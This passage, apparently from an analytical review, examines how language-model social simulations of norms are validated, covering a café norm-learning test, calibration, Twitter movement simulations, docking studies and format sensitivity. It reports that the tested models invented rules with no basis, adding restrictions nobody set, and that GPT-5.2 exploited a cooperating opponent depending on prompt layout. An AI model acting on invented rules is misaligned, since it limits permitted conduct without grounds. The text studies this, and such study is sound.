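The newcomer has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It can break the rule at any time, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks it. The other agents follow scripts, and at least one of them doesn't know the rule, so the newcomer also sees others being sanctioned. For 200 steps, the model controls the newcomer and keeps a written guess at the rule. It then keeps its final guess through three new scenes in the same café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library. The researchers arranged these scenes so that the shortest route always breaks the rule. A run counts as a joint success if the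 newcomer finishes its errands without breaking the rule.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same place | Joint success, new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models' difficulty was finding the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol followed most rules once it was told what they were, and Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands. What the strongest models did learn mostly carried over to a new place, which is encouraging.

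The human row does not show that people are better at this, because it counts only the best performer under each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people only to check that the tasks were solvable, and each played under two of the 25 norms, so about four people played under each norm. If every person had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed with probability 1 − 0.59⁴, or 88%. Nobody has reported average human performance, which could therefore be well below that of Claude Opus 5.

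How the models learned is more informative than their scores. Li and colleagues found that the rules models stated improved most after the model's own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any penalty, but did not revise the rule until it was penalised itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

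People can learn how a queue works by watching someone else get a dirty look. If agents learn mainly from their own punishment, a norm will spread through a simulated society much more slowly, or only to the agents who are punished. NormGym even makes learning from others unusually easy, because every violation draws an immediate and unmistakable mark, unlike in the New York queues.

The models also invented rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% had no basis in the real norm. In one case, it worked out the shape of the queue correctly but then invented areas that nobody could enter. Training on such statements would teach a model imaginary norms along with real ones.

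Li and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Joint success was 0% for the untrained model, 3.9% after training it to pick the right rule from a list, and 2.0% after training it to choose permissible actions. Training it only to judge whether other agents' actions broke the rule left joint success at 0%. Training it both to choose actions and to judge others worked best, at 13.7% (7 of 51 test runs). But the model's stated rule still hardly changed when it saw how other agents behaved, so practice with sanctions taught it some compliance without teaching it to learn from the community around it. A larger model might gain more.

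## Tests against real-world data and against several patterns at once

Laboratory experiments put people and agents into the same small, artificial situation. A model trained on agents has to work outside the laboratory, so researchers have also compared simulations with records of what people did in everyday life. Modellers have argued about how to make such comparisons since the 1960s, and most of their advice still applies.

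### Fitting on one set of data and testing on another

Most simulations have adjustable settings, such as how strongly neighbours influence an agent. Calibration means choosing these settings so that the output fits known data. Suppose a modeller simulates a ticket queue in which passengers object to an intruder with probability *p*. Observers at the station count objections to 52 of 100 weekday intrusions, so she sets *p* to 0.52. The simulation now matches the weekday figure, but only because she put it in. To test the simulation, she needs data she did not use to set *p*, perhaps from weekends or from another country. If weekend passengers object to only 30 of 100 intrusions, the simulation fails for weekends.

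Modellers also check inputs, mechanisms and outputs separately. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the published version of Larooij and Törnberg's review (2025), describes a three-stage scheme from 1967 in which modellers state the model's assumptions, test them against data where possible, and then compare the whole model's behaviour with that of the real system. In the queue, the inputs include the mix of passengers, the mechanism is the rule by which a passenger decides whether to object, and the output is the share of intrusions that draw an objection.

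As with Epstein's fern, a simulation can match the real output through the wrong mechanism. The economists Paul Windrum, Giorgio Fagiolo and Alessio Moneta discussed this in 2007 as a core problem of agent-based modelling. For example, every passenger in one simulation might object half the time, while in another, commuters always object and tourists never do. If half the passengers are commuters, both simulations give 50%. At rush hour, when nearly everyone is a commuter, the first still gives 50% but the second gives almost 100%. Telling them apart requires data on who objects or data from rush hour.

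Researchers can easily calibrate a language-model simulation without noticing. Larooij and Törnberg observe that calibration in this field mostly means rewording the prompt, generally to make the behaviour look more convincing. A researcher who rewords a prompt after looking at the test data can no longer use that data as a test, even if no numerical parameter has changed.

Two of the seven simulations in *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) show the difference between fitting a simulation to real data and testing it against them. In one, 600 simulated consumers buy cars in Germany, and the simulated market shares differ from official registrations by an average of only 0.44 percentage points. But the method adjusts the simulated shares using the real registrations, so Zhang and colleagues call the result a reconstruction and make no claim about forecasting.

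In the other, 300 simulated firms answer the monthly survey behind an index of US manufacturing. Zhang and colleagues fitted the simulation on data from 2015 to 2018, developed it on data from 2019 to 2021, and tested it on later months. The last 32 of these came after the language model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In those months the simulation's average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming that the index would not change. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 17 of 29 months (58.6%), and market forecasters did so in 15 (51.7%). Only the strict separation of periods made it possible to see how small this advantage was. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the simulated survey, but a difference of two months could easily be luck.

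### What 35 simulations offered as validation

Few studies test their simulations this carefully. Larooij and Törnberg sorted the evidence in 35 simulations with interacting language-model agents into five kinds, and a study can have more than one main kind.

| Kind of evidence | Main evidence | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People or language models judge the behaviour | 12 | 2 |
| Results resemble a well-known social pattern | 14 | 6 |
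| Comparison with human data | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with similar models | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgments of believability. Only one person sorted the studies, so another reader might move a few between rows, but that would hardly change the overall result.

Believability is poor evidence of operational validity, partly because the judges are unreliable. Larooij and Törnberg cite research in which untrained people struggled to tell generated text from human text, and other research in which language models favoured their own output. Even a perfect judge could not tell from a single conversation how often a behaviour occurs in the simulation. A bystander's sharp word to a queue-jumper is equally believable whether bystanders speak up 10% or 90% of the time.

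Objective measurements can test the wrong thing too. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of simulations that are meant to test how a platform's algorithm affects its users but are validated only by showing that the agents write like people. The algorithm's effect depends on when users share a post or form a connection, so validation should compare when agents and people do these things. They propose that, at a minimum, the evidence should concern the outcome or mechanism the model is meant to study, it should come from human data, and the results should hold up over several runs.

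Most of the studies ran their simulation once, probably because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100 steps takes 100,000 calls to a language model, which cost about $5 with a cheap model and $100 with a better one at mid-2025 prices. A modest check that runs every combination of ten values for two settings ten times takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 to $100,000. That is a small expense compared with training a large model on bad data from the simulation.

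A simulation needs less supporting evidence when its purpose is less ambitious. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how AI companies, customers and regulators respond to benchmarks, and describes the result as a way to generate hypotheses that others can test. It uses rule-based agents, which need little compute, for statistical results, and a few runs with language models mainly to inspect the agents' reasoning.

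### Three social movements on Twitter

*Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024), one of the more careful comparisons with human data, simulates Twitter users during disputes about norms. The disputes involved the MeToo movement against sexual harassment, *Roe v. Wade* (the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States), and Black Lives Matter.

Each simulation contained 1,000 real users. GPT-3.5 played the 300 most influential and active ones, using their profiles, earlier tweets and the accounts they followed. The other 700 were represented only by an attitude between −1 and 1, which changed by a simple rule. Under one such rule, called bounded confidence, user *i* listens to user *j* only if their attitudes *a* are close enough:

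change in *aᵢ* = α · (*aⱼ* − *aᵢ*) if |*aⱼ* − *aᵢ*| < ε, and otherwise 0.

For MeToo, calibration gave α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. A user at 0.5 therefore moves to 0.52 after hearing from someone at 0.7, but ignores someone at 0.9. Mou and colleagues tried five rules of this type, each with and without the users played by GPT-3.5.

They calibrated the rules on one week of each movement and tested the simulations on another week. The table gives the highest correlation between the simulated and real average attitude over the 14 steps of the test week.

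| Movement | Calibration | Test | Rules only | With GPT-3.5 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 15–22 October 2017 | 6–13 January 2018 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 2–9 May 2022 | 24 June–1 July 2022 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black Lives Matter | 25 May–1 June 2020 | 2–9 June 2020 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Adding the GPT-3.5 users raised the correlation for all five rules in all three movements. The gain was largest where a rule alone had the direction of change wrong. For *Roe v. Wade*, the correlation for bounded confidence rose from −0.78 to 0.36. The calibration targeted the average and spread of attitudes, not their movement over time, so the correlations were not simply a product of the calibration. This is decent evidence that language models improve simple rules when they play opinion leaders.

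The size of the correlations is much less certain. With 14 steps, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9, even assuming the steps are independent, which they are not. The best rule also differed between movements, and nobody could have known which to choose before seeing the test results. Using bounded confidence for every movement would have given correlations of 0.70, 0.36 and 0.12.

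However, adding the GPT-3.5 users moved the overall average attitude further from the real one in 8 of the 15 comparisons. The results also depended on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the MeToo correlation under bounded confidence from 0.70 to 0.44, but raised the best *Roe v. Wade* correlation from 0.76 to 0.88.

Some information from the test weeks also reached the agents. They received real news, which is reasonable in a study of responses to news. But for MeToo, Mou and colleagues included Donald Trump's endorsement of Roy Moore, a Senate candidate accused of sexual misconduct, because the real tweets discussed it. Their published example prompt is dated January 2018, but the user's profile expresses support for Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, who became running mates in 2020, so at least one profile contained information from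 after the simulated date. GPT-3.5's training data also covered the MeToo and Black Lives Matter weeks. It ended before the *Roe v. Wade* decision, the event for which the GPT-3.5 users improved the best rule least, although they improved the weaker rules a good deal.

### High accuracy with a low F1 score

Mou and colleagues also tested whether each GPT-3.5 user took the same stance as the real person in the same situation. Accuracy was high, at 0.97 for MeToo, 0.94 for *Roe v. Wade* and 0.90 for Black Lives Matter, but the F1 scores were only 0.34, 0.34 and 0.37.

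The F1 score combines two quantities for each stance. Precision is the share of the agents' "oppose" messages, for example, where the real person also opposed. Recall is the share of the real "oppose" messages that the agents reproduced. The score for one stance is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

and the reported figure is the plain average over "support", "neutral" and "oppose". A rare stance therefore counts as much as a common one.

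Of the 2,214 real messages in the MeToo test, 2,166 were supportive, 33 were neutral and 15 were opposed. A program that labels every message "support" would have an accuracy of 0.978. Its F1 would be 0.989 for "support" (precision 0.978, recall 1) and 0 for the other two stances, so its average F1 would be 0.33.

| Movement | Agents' accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "support" | Agents' F1 | F1 of always answering "support" |
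|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.336 | 0.330 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.899 | 0.962 | 0.374 | 0.327 |

So the agents were less accurate than a program that ignores its input, and their F1 scores were barely better. They were also less accurate than such a program at predicting whether a user would write a new post or retweet someone else's. The agents were right 73%, 67% and 78% of the time, while always answering "retweet" would have been right 81%, 94% and 91% of the time.

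Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents struggle to produce anything but support. This is a serious problem for training, because the agents' mix of stances doesn't match that of real users. We can't learn much more from the test because it contains so little dissent. Its users were people who had joined the conversation about a movement, and the researchers also removed messages that would be hard for a language model to label. GPT-3.5 both played the users and labeled the stances, although human checkers agreed with 93% of its labels in a sample of 100 messages per category.

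### Predicting what a user will write

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which a model has to predict the comment a particular person wrote. The model sees a post or news article, along with 3 to 29 of the person's earlier replies, a short biography inferred from them, or both. Schwager and colleagues tested three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 650 users in each of three languages. They then fine-tuned the models on replies from 3,800 other users per language and tested them again.

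They measured the overlap in wording with a score called BLEU, where higher is better. For meaning, they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between the two lists, which runs from 0 to 2. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with both histories and biographies:

| Language | Wording, before → after fine-tuning | Distance in meaning, before → after |
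|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 → 0.083 | 0.420 → 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 → 0.095 | 0.509 → 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

In English, fine-tuning brought the comments closer to the real ones in both form and meaning. In Luxembourgish, it made their wording and length more realistic but moved their meaning further from that of the real comments, with all three models. A judge rating believability might well have preferred the fine-tuned comments. A person's real replies were also more useful for simulating them than a biography, which became redundant after fine-tuning. This fits Suchecki and Florès's doubts about longer personas.

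Low scores are partly unavoidable, since nobody could guess a stranger's exact words. A more useful test for norms would compare what the predicted and real comments approve or disapprove of. In one published example, someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user and the original model both replied sympathetically, but the fine-tuned model wrote "You should be grateful you have a job." An average distance in meaning does not separate reversals like this from harmless differences in phrasing.

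The test also uses only posts that the person answered, so it cannot show how well a model predicts silence, which was a common response in the New York queues. Mou and colleagues' individual test has the same gap. Their agents could choose to do nothing, but the Twitter data recorded only posts and retweets, so the researchers removed that option from the test.

### Using several patterns as filters

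Every test so far compares a simulation with one or two kinds of data. Ecologists had a similar problem with models of forests and animal populations, because many different models could reproduce any single observation. In 2005, Volker Grimm and colleagues described a solution in *Science* called pattern-oriented modelling. The modeller chooses several patterns at different levels, such as individuals, groups and whole populations. Each pattern may be weak evidence alone, but the modeller rejects any candidate model that fails to reproduce even one of them.

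Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey, for example, compared three rules for how trout choose where to feed. They tested each rule against six patterns in the behaviour of real fish, including responses to floods and predators. Only one rule reproduced all six.

Researchers can apply the same method to norms with the public goods game, for which human experiments provide at least four patterns:

1. Without punishment, contributions fall over the rounds.
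2. With punishment, they usually rise.
3. Individuals fall into types. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found in 2001 that about half of their participants gave more when others gave more, while nearly a third gave nothing.
4. Societies differ in how often people punish those who contribute more than they do.

Here are three invented simulators. A uses simple rule-following agents that all give slightly less than the group's average in the previous round, and more after a fine. B uses language-model agents with personas from many countries. C uses language-model agents based on interviews with people in one city. The percentages are average contributions in the first and last rounds.

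| Pattern | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions fall without punishment | 50% → 20%, pass | 80% → 78%, fail | 55% → 20%, pass |
| Contributions rise with punishment | 50% → 75%, pass | 80% → 79%, fail | 55% → 80%, pass |
| Individuals fall into types | One type, fail | Several types, pass | Several types, pass |
| Societies differ in punishing high contributors | No difference, fail | Clear differences, pass | No difference, fail |

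A researcher who checked only the first two patterns would accept A, even though its agents are all the same, and one who checked only the last two would accept B, even though punishment has no effect in it. None of the three simulators matches all four patterns, but their failures show what to repair. C might be good enough for questions about its own city. To train a model for users around the world, its designers would need to add interviews from more places and test it again.

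The researcher has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. Otherwise, if C's contributions had fallen only from 55% to 45%, the researcher might have counted that as a fall too. The researcher also can't test the simulator against a pattern used to tune it.

### How much a joint test rules out

Suppose a simulator with the wrong mechanism still has a one in three chance of reproducing any given pattern. Its chance of reproducing four independent patterns is (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%.

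Testing against several patterns helps less if researchers try many versions of a simulator. The chance that at least one of three wrong simulators passes is 70% with one pattern and 3.7% with four. But someone who tries 20 unrelated wrong prompts has a 22% chance of finding one that passes all four. Researchers should therefore report how many versions they tried.

Dependence between patterns also weakens the test. The first two patterns may have a common cause. If agents give roughly what others give, a few free riders will lower everyone's contributions, and fines that make the free riders contribute will raise them. If a wrong simulator that passes the first test has an 80% chance of passing the second, its chance of passing all four is 1/3 × 0.8 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 3%. If every later pattern depended on the earlier ones to the same degree, the chance would be 1/3 × 0.8³, or 17%, which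 is about half the chance of passing a single test.

Unlike an ecological model, a language model could reproduce all four patterns together because it has memorized the published papers that report them, without any of the mechanisms behind them. One remedy, suggested by Bin Tareaf's altered games, is to include patterns from games with changed payoffs or from new human experiments that are not in any model's training data. Even the familiar patterns ruled out models in his results, since no model matched people's last-round contributions.

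### Data on approval

Researchers can draw on several kinds of data about norms outside the laboratory. Besides the World Values Survey, at least two large international surveys measure approval. In 2011, Michele Gelfand and colleagues asked people in 33 nations how appropriate 12 kinds of behaviour, such as arguing or eating, would be in 15 situations, such as a library or a funeral. In 2021, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues published a survey from 57 societies about which reactions to a norm violation, such as gossip or confrontation, people consider appropriate. These surveys record approval directly, but they rely on what people say about imagined situations. Field experiments like Milgram's record real sanctions, though usually in one place and for one norm. Social media provide far more data, mostly about behaviour.

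Data on what people do often don't show what they approve of. A passenger who says nothing to a queue-jumper may approve, may not have noticed, or may be furious but afraid of a fight. Even a strong norm may produce hardly any visible sanctions if nearly everyone follows it. On social media, people can share a post to endorse it or to mock it. Moderators also delete the comments they find most objectionable, as they did on the news site that supplied Schwager and colleagues' Luxembourgish data. A simulation calibrated on the remaining comments would have no examples of the behaviour that drew the strongest disapproval.

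Researchers could partly avoid this problem by collecting both kinds of data about the same events. They might record how bystanders react to a queue-jumper, then ask them what they thought and what they believed the others thought. A simulated society would have to match the objections, the silences and the private opinions behind both. Matching all three is much harder than matching any one of them, and much closer to what a normative training signal requires.

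## Comparisons with other simulations and with altered versions of the same one

For most norms, nobody has collected human data of that kind. Researchers can still compare a simulation with another of the same thing, or change a detail that shouldn't matter and run it again. Neither comparison shows directly whether the agents resemble people, but either can show that a result depends on arbitrary choices in the program.

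### The first docking study

In the 1990s the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a model of how culture spreads. Its agents represent villages on a square grid. In the main version each village has five attributes, such as a form of dress or a religious practice, and each attribute starts at one of 15 values, chosen at random. At every step the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one attribute. If the two villages have the same value for that attribute, the first copies the neighbour's value for an attribute on which they differ. Villages with a lot in common therefore soon become identical, and villages with nothing in common never influence each other. The run ends when all neighbours are either identical or completely different. Axelrod counted the regions of identical villages that remained and found, surprisingly, that larger grids ended with more regions up to a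 point, and then with fewer.

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had meanwhile built Sugarscape, whose agents move around a landscape, eat sugar, trade, fight, reproduce and pass on culture. In *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996), Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues tested whether Sugarscape could reproduce Axelrod's results. They called this docking, after the docking of different kinds of spacecraft in orbit. Axtell switched off everything in Sugarscape except culture, put one motionless agent on every cell and let each agent see only its four neighbours. He also replaced the landscape's joined opposite edges with borders, and Sugarscape's rule for passing on culture with Axelrod's.

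The team at first missed one difference between the programs. Sugarscape changed the neighbour's culture, whereas Axelrod's program changed the culture of the agent whose turn it was. Agents on the border have fewer neighbours, so they changed less often in Sugarscape. Axtell noticed this two months later and corrected it before producing the final results. The team knew about another difference but thought it too small to matter. Axelrod's program picked an agent at random for every step, so some agents acted several times before others acted once. Sugarscape went through all the agents in random order before any of them acted again.

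The researchers made twelve comparisons. Nine used different numbers of attributes and values on a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs each, and three used different grid sizes, with 40 runs each. Eleven showed no significant difference, but in five of those both programs ended with a single region every time, so they were easy to match. The exception was the 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23. When Axtell made Sugarscape select agents the way Axelrod's program did, its average rose to 14.8 and the difference was no longer significant. The researchers' explanation was that Sugarscape had given agents equal turns, which spreads influence more evenly and makes cultures converge further.

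Four experienced modellers had dismissed a detail that was removing about 40% of the regions, and they discovered its effect only because they had a second program to compare with. A society of language-model agents has many such details, including who speaks first and whether agents see one another's verdicts all at once or one at a time.

The team also used docking to find out which parts of Sugarscape affect culture. With fixed agents on a 10 × 10 grid, about 21 cultures survived on average. When the agents could move, 1.1 survived. When the program paired agents at random regardless of location, one culture remained in each of ten runs. A simulated society in which every agent can talk to every other might lose its minority norms in the same way, however varied its personas are.

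### Three kinds of equivalence

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three senses in which two simulations can be equivalent:

- Numerical identity: they produce exactly the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence: over many runs, they produce distributions of results that statistical tests cannot tell apart.
- Relational equivalence: their results show the same internal relationships, for example that one quantity falls as another rises.

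Before the correction, the two programs had relational equivalence, because in both the 20 × 20 grid ended with fewer regions than the 10 × 10 grid. That was enough for Axelrod's theoretical point but would not be enough for training. Suppose agents in one simulated queue object to 50% of strangers who push in and 30% of friends who take a saved place, and agents in another object to 90% and 70%. Agents in both queues object to strangers more often than to friends, but a model trained on the first would learn that most people accept saved places, while one trained on the second would learn that most people object to them.

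A researcher also has to decide when in a run to compare simulations. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, discuss replication, which means writing a new program from the description of an old one. They point out that the two programs may match at the end of a run, at several points along the way, or throughout. Matching throughout is the hardest, and they consider it closest to the spirit of agent-based modelling, which studies how patterns develop. It is also the relevant standard for methods that train on whole conversations.

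Wilensky and Rand list six things that can differ between an original simulation and its replication: the time of the work, the hardware, the programming language, the toolkit, the algorithms and the authors. They rank time as the least likely to change the results. That ranking doesn't hold for simulations that use language models, because a company can update the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in 2023. If the company withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the original run.

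Replication also tests whether the published description is complete. Axelrod's model can be described in a few paragraphs, but his colleagues still had to meet with him to resolve ambiguities. The description of a language-model society would have to include the exact text and layout of every prompt.

### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

Axtell and colleagues noticed a flaw in their own method. A standard significance test starts from the assumption that two simulations produce the same distribution of results, and researchers reject that assumption only on strong evidence. A few runs rarely provide strong evidence, so a researcher who wants two simulations to look equivalent has an incentive to run them as few times as possible.

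Their own failure on the 20 × 20 grid illustrates this. They compared grid sizes with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 40 runs of each program, a gap above 0.304 is significant, and they observed a gap of 0.5. With ten runs of each, the threshold would have been about 0.6, so the same gap would not have been significant, and the team would have had no reason to look at the order in which agents act.

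One suggestion is to reverse the burden of proof, so that two simulations count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference larger than a tolerance the researcher states. Suppose bystanders object to about half of the intrusions in two simulated queues, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. With 100 intrusions in each queue, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 14 points in each direction, so the simulations cannot pass even if their observed shares are identical. With 2,000 intrusions in each, it extends about 3 points. If the observed difference is then 1 point, the interval runs from −2 to 4, and the simulations pass. Extra runs make equivalent simulations more likely to pass and different ones less likely to.

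Two programs that involve chance will almost never agree perfectly, so any comparison between them has to allow some difference. That tolerance has to depend on the intended use, like the acceptable error that Sargent asks modellers to fix in advance. A 5-point difference may be harmless when 90% of people disapprove of something but serious when 52% do.

### Ten classical models with language-model agents

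Zhang and colleagues ran what amounts to a large docking study as part of SOCIOVERSE2. They replaced the agents' rules with a language model in ten classical agent-based models, including Schelling's model of segregation and models of a traffic jam, a flock of birds, a spreading rumour and a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The language model received the same observations and chose from the same kinds of action as the original agents.

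For each classical model, they chose a few measures, such as the number of satisfied residents, and averaged each measure over ten runs with the original rules. A run's consistency score depends on how far its measures *mᵢ* are from those averages *rᵢ*:

score = 1 − √( (1/*k*) Σ ((*mᵢ* − *rᵢ*)/*rᵢ*)² ),

where *k* is the number of measures. If a run has two measures and misses one average by 10% and the other by 20%, it scores 1 − √((0.01 + 0.04)/2), or 0.84. Runs with the original rules also fall short of 1, because chance makes them differ from one another.

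| Source of the agents' decisions | Average score | Runs of each classical model |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 0.911 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.900 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.898 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.885 | 3 |

The language models scored almost as high as the rule-based runs, and the remaining gap may be partly an artefact. The ten rule-based runs that were scored seem to be the same ten that make up the average. If so, each run pulled the average towards itself, and correcting for this would lower the rule-based runs' score to about 0.90, level with the two best language models.

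But a high score doesn't show that the two kinds of run have the same distribution of outcomes, because the score ignores the direction of errors. Suppose runs with the original rules end 10% above the average half the time and 10% below it the other half, while runs with a language model always end 10% above it. Both would score 0.90, although only the language-model runs are biased. Runs that vary too little can also score high. In a model of traders who each try to be in the minority, runs with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than runs with the original rules. They ended closer to the rules' average than the rules' own runs did, probably because they varied too little.

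The gap was widest in the prisoner's dilemma. Its agents play fixed strategies against one another, so the results with the original rules hardly vary and even small deviations lower the score. This game comes closest of the ten to testing cooperation, but the low scores probably reflect mistakes in carrying out the strategies and are little evidence of how cooperative the language models are.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the agents knew in Schelling's model. When the language model received only the numbers that the rule uses, every resident was satisfied by step 12, as under the rule. When it also received a verbal description of the neighbourhood and a persona that included moving costs and patience, residents moved less readily, and the city took until step 18 to reach the same fully segregated state. Comparing only the final states would have missed this difference. Real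 people weigh the cost of moving, so the slower version may be more realistic, but establishing that would require data on real moves.

### One language-model agent in a crowd

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change to Schelling's model. They gave one agent a language model and used it only to decide which neighbours were similar. In the original, an agent compares its colour with its neighbours'. Here, neighbours of one colour said "Sky is beautiful" and neighbours of the other said "Fire is beautiful", and the language model had to infer which ones shared its agent's taste for blue or red. The original rule then determined whether the agent was happy and whether it moved.

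They first tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on this task outside the simulation. The two smallest failed. When told to play an agent that likes only red, both classed someone who praised the sky and disparaged fire as similar to that agent. The two larger models made no mistakes, so they used the cheaper one. This kind of check takes little effort and would suit any simulated society, since an agent's opinion of a scene is useful only if the agent can understand the scene.

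They then compared the full simulations by statistical model checking, which reruns a simulation until its estimates reach a chosen precision. They required 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1 for the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps, and twenty runs were enough. The original and altered models did not differ significantly at any step. In both, the share of happy agents rose from about 65% to nearly 100%.

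Setting the accuracy first removes the incentive to stop early, but the two versions were almost certain to match in this comparison. The grid held about 320 agents, so one agent that was unhappy at every step would lower the share of happy agents by about 0.3 percentage points, apart from any effect on its neighbours. That is too small to detect with an interval up to 10 points wide. The study does show that the set-up works and how long it takes to run. The original took 2 seconds, and the version with one language-model agent took 8,917 seconds. If all 320 agents used the language model and the calls ran one after another on the same machine, the same 20 runs would take about 33 days.

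### What agreement between simulations shows

Agreement with a classical model is only as informative as that model. Axtell and colleagues say that docking, or testing whether two models produce the same results, does not replace comparison with the real world. Schelling's rule was never meant to describe accurately how families choose a home, so reproducing his results shows only that a language-model society can do what a simple rule does.

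The language models may also have memorized the classical results, as they may have memorized famous experiments on people. This is easier to fix with docking, because the reference is a program that a researcher can change. She might write a version of Schelling's model in which residents leave when too many of their neighbours resemble them, run it to get a result that no textbook contains, and then put language-model agents in the same situation. With human experiments, she would need new participants for every new reference result.

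This works best with a rule-based model that already fits people reasonably well. In Bin Tareaf's public goods games, simple agents that cooperate if others do came closer to human behaviour than almost every language model. Researchers could use such agents to predict contributions in variants of the game not yet run with people, if those variants are close to games where the rule is known to work.

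Agreement between two language models is harder to interpret, because they are trained on much of the same text. Zhang and colleagues found that the three language models they tested scored high on the same classical models and low on the same others. They take this as evidence that the task matters more than the choice of language model, but models trained on similar text would also tend to make similar mistakes.

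Agreement between two simulated societies is much weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each is wrong about 30% of norms, where each norm is a yes-or-no question of whether most people approve of something. If their errors are independent, both are right about 49% of norms and both are wrong about 9%, so when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 80% of the time. Both are then right about 64% of norms and wrong about 24%, so when they agree, they are right only 73% of the time, barely better than the 70% from using one alone.

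Disagreement between simulations is more useful than agreement. If one simulated society approves of saving places in a queue and another doesn't, at least one of them is wrong about what most people think, and a developer can learn this without a survey. A developer with a small budget for human annotators could spend it on the cases where simulations built on different models disagree.

### The same persona in three formats

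A researcher who has no second simulation for comparison can alter the one she has. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a language model. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both copies had the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive.

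The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a list of bullet points and a table, and ran each version 30 times. Cooperation between copies of GPT-5.2 was 76 percentage points lower with the bullet points than with the paragraph. For DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 point. The team's fuller study from October 2026, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reports nearly the same figures for bullet points and also gives figures for the table.

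| Model | Change in cooperation, bullet points instead of a paragraph | Change in cooperation, table instead of a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

The paragraph mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence, while the bullet points and the table both make it a separate instruction, in the same words. This difference in wording might explain the results for Gemini, since the bullet points and the table had the same effect on it. But copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table and 23% with the bullet points, so for that model the layout itself made most of the difference.

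Testing one agent at a time would not have predicted these results. When GPT-5.2 played four simple programmed opponents, switching from the paragraph to bullet points changed its cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 points when two copies played each other. Switching to the table changed it by 59 points against the programmed opponents but by 1 point between two copies. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* attributes these differences to interaction, which can amplify or dampen the effect of a format. That makes sense for the bullet points, since one defection can set off a series of retaliations.

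However, interaction can't fully explain the table's effect. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, so it must have cooperated in practically every round with the paragraph and defected in practically every round with the table, including the first. Yet when two copies with the table played each other, they cooperated almost throughout, so most copies must have cooperated in the first round, before seeing any of the other player's moves. Something else probably differed between the two set-ups, perhaps how the prompt described the opponent.

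Whether GPT-5.2 exploited someone who always cooperates depended on whether its persona was written as a paragraph or a table, even though this is about as clear a moral question as this game can pose.

### An echo chamber

The team also simulated a social network of 100 agents who argue for 15 rounds about whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent's position stays fixed. In every round, the active agents see recent posts from their neighbours and can post, repost, reply or do nothing. The team measured the share of reposts and replies that are between agents on the same side.

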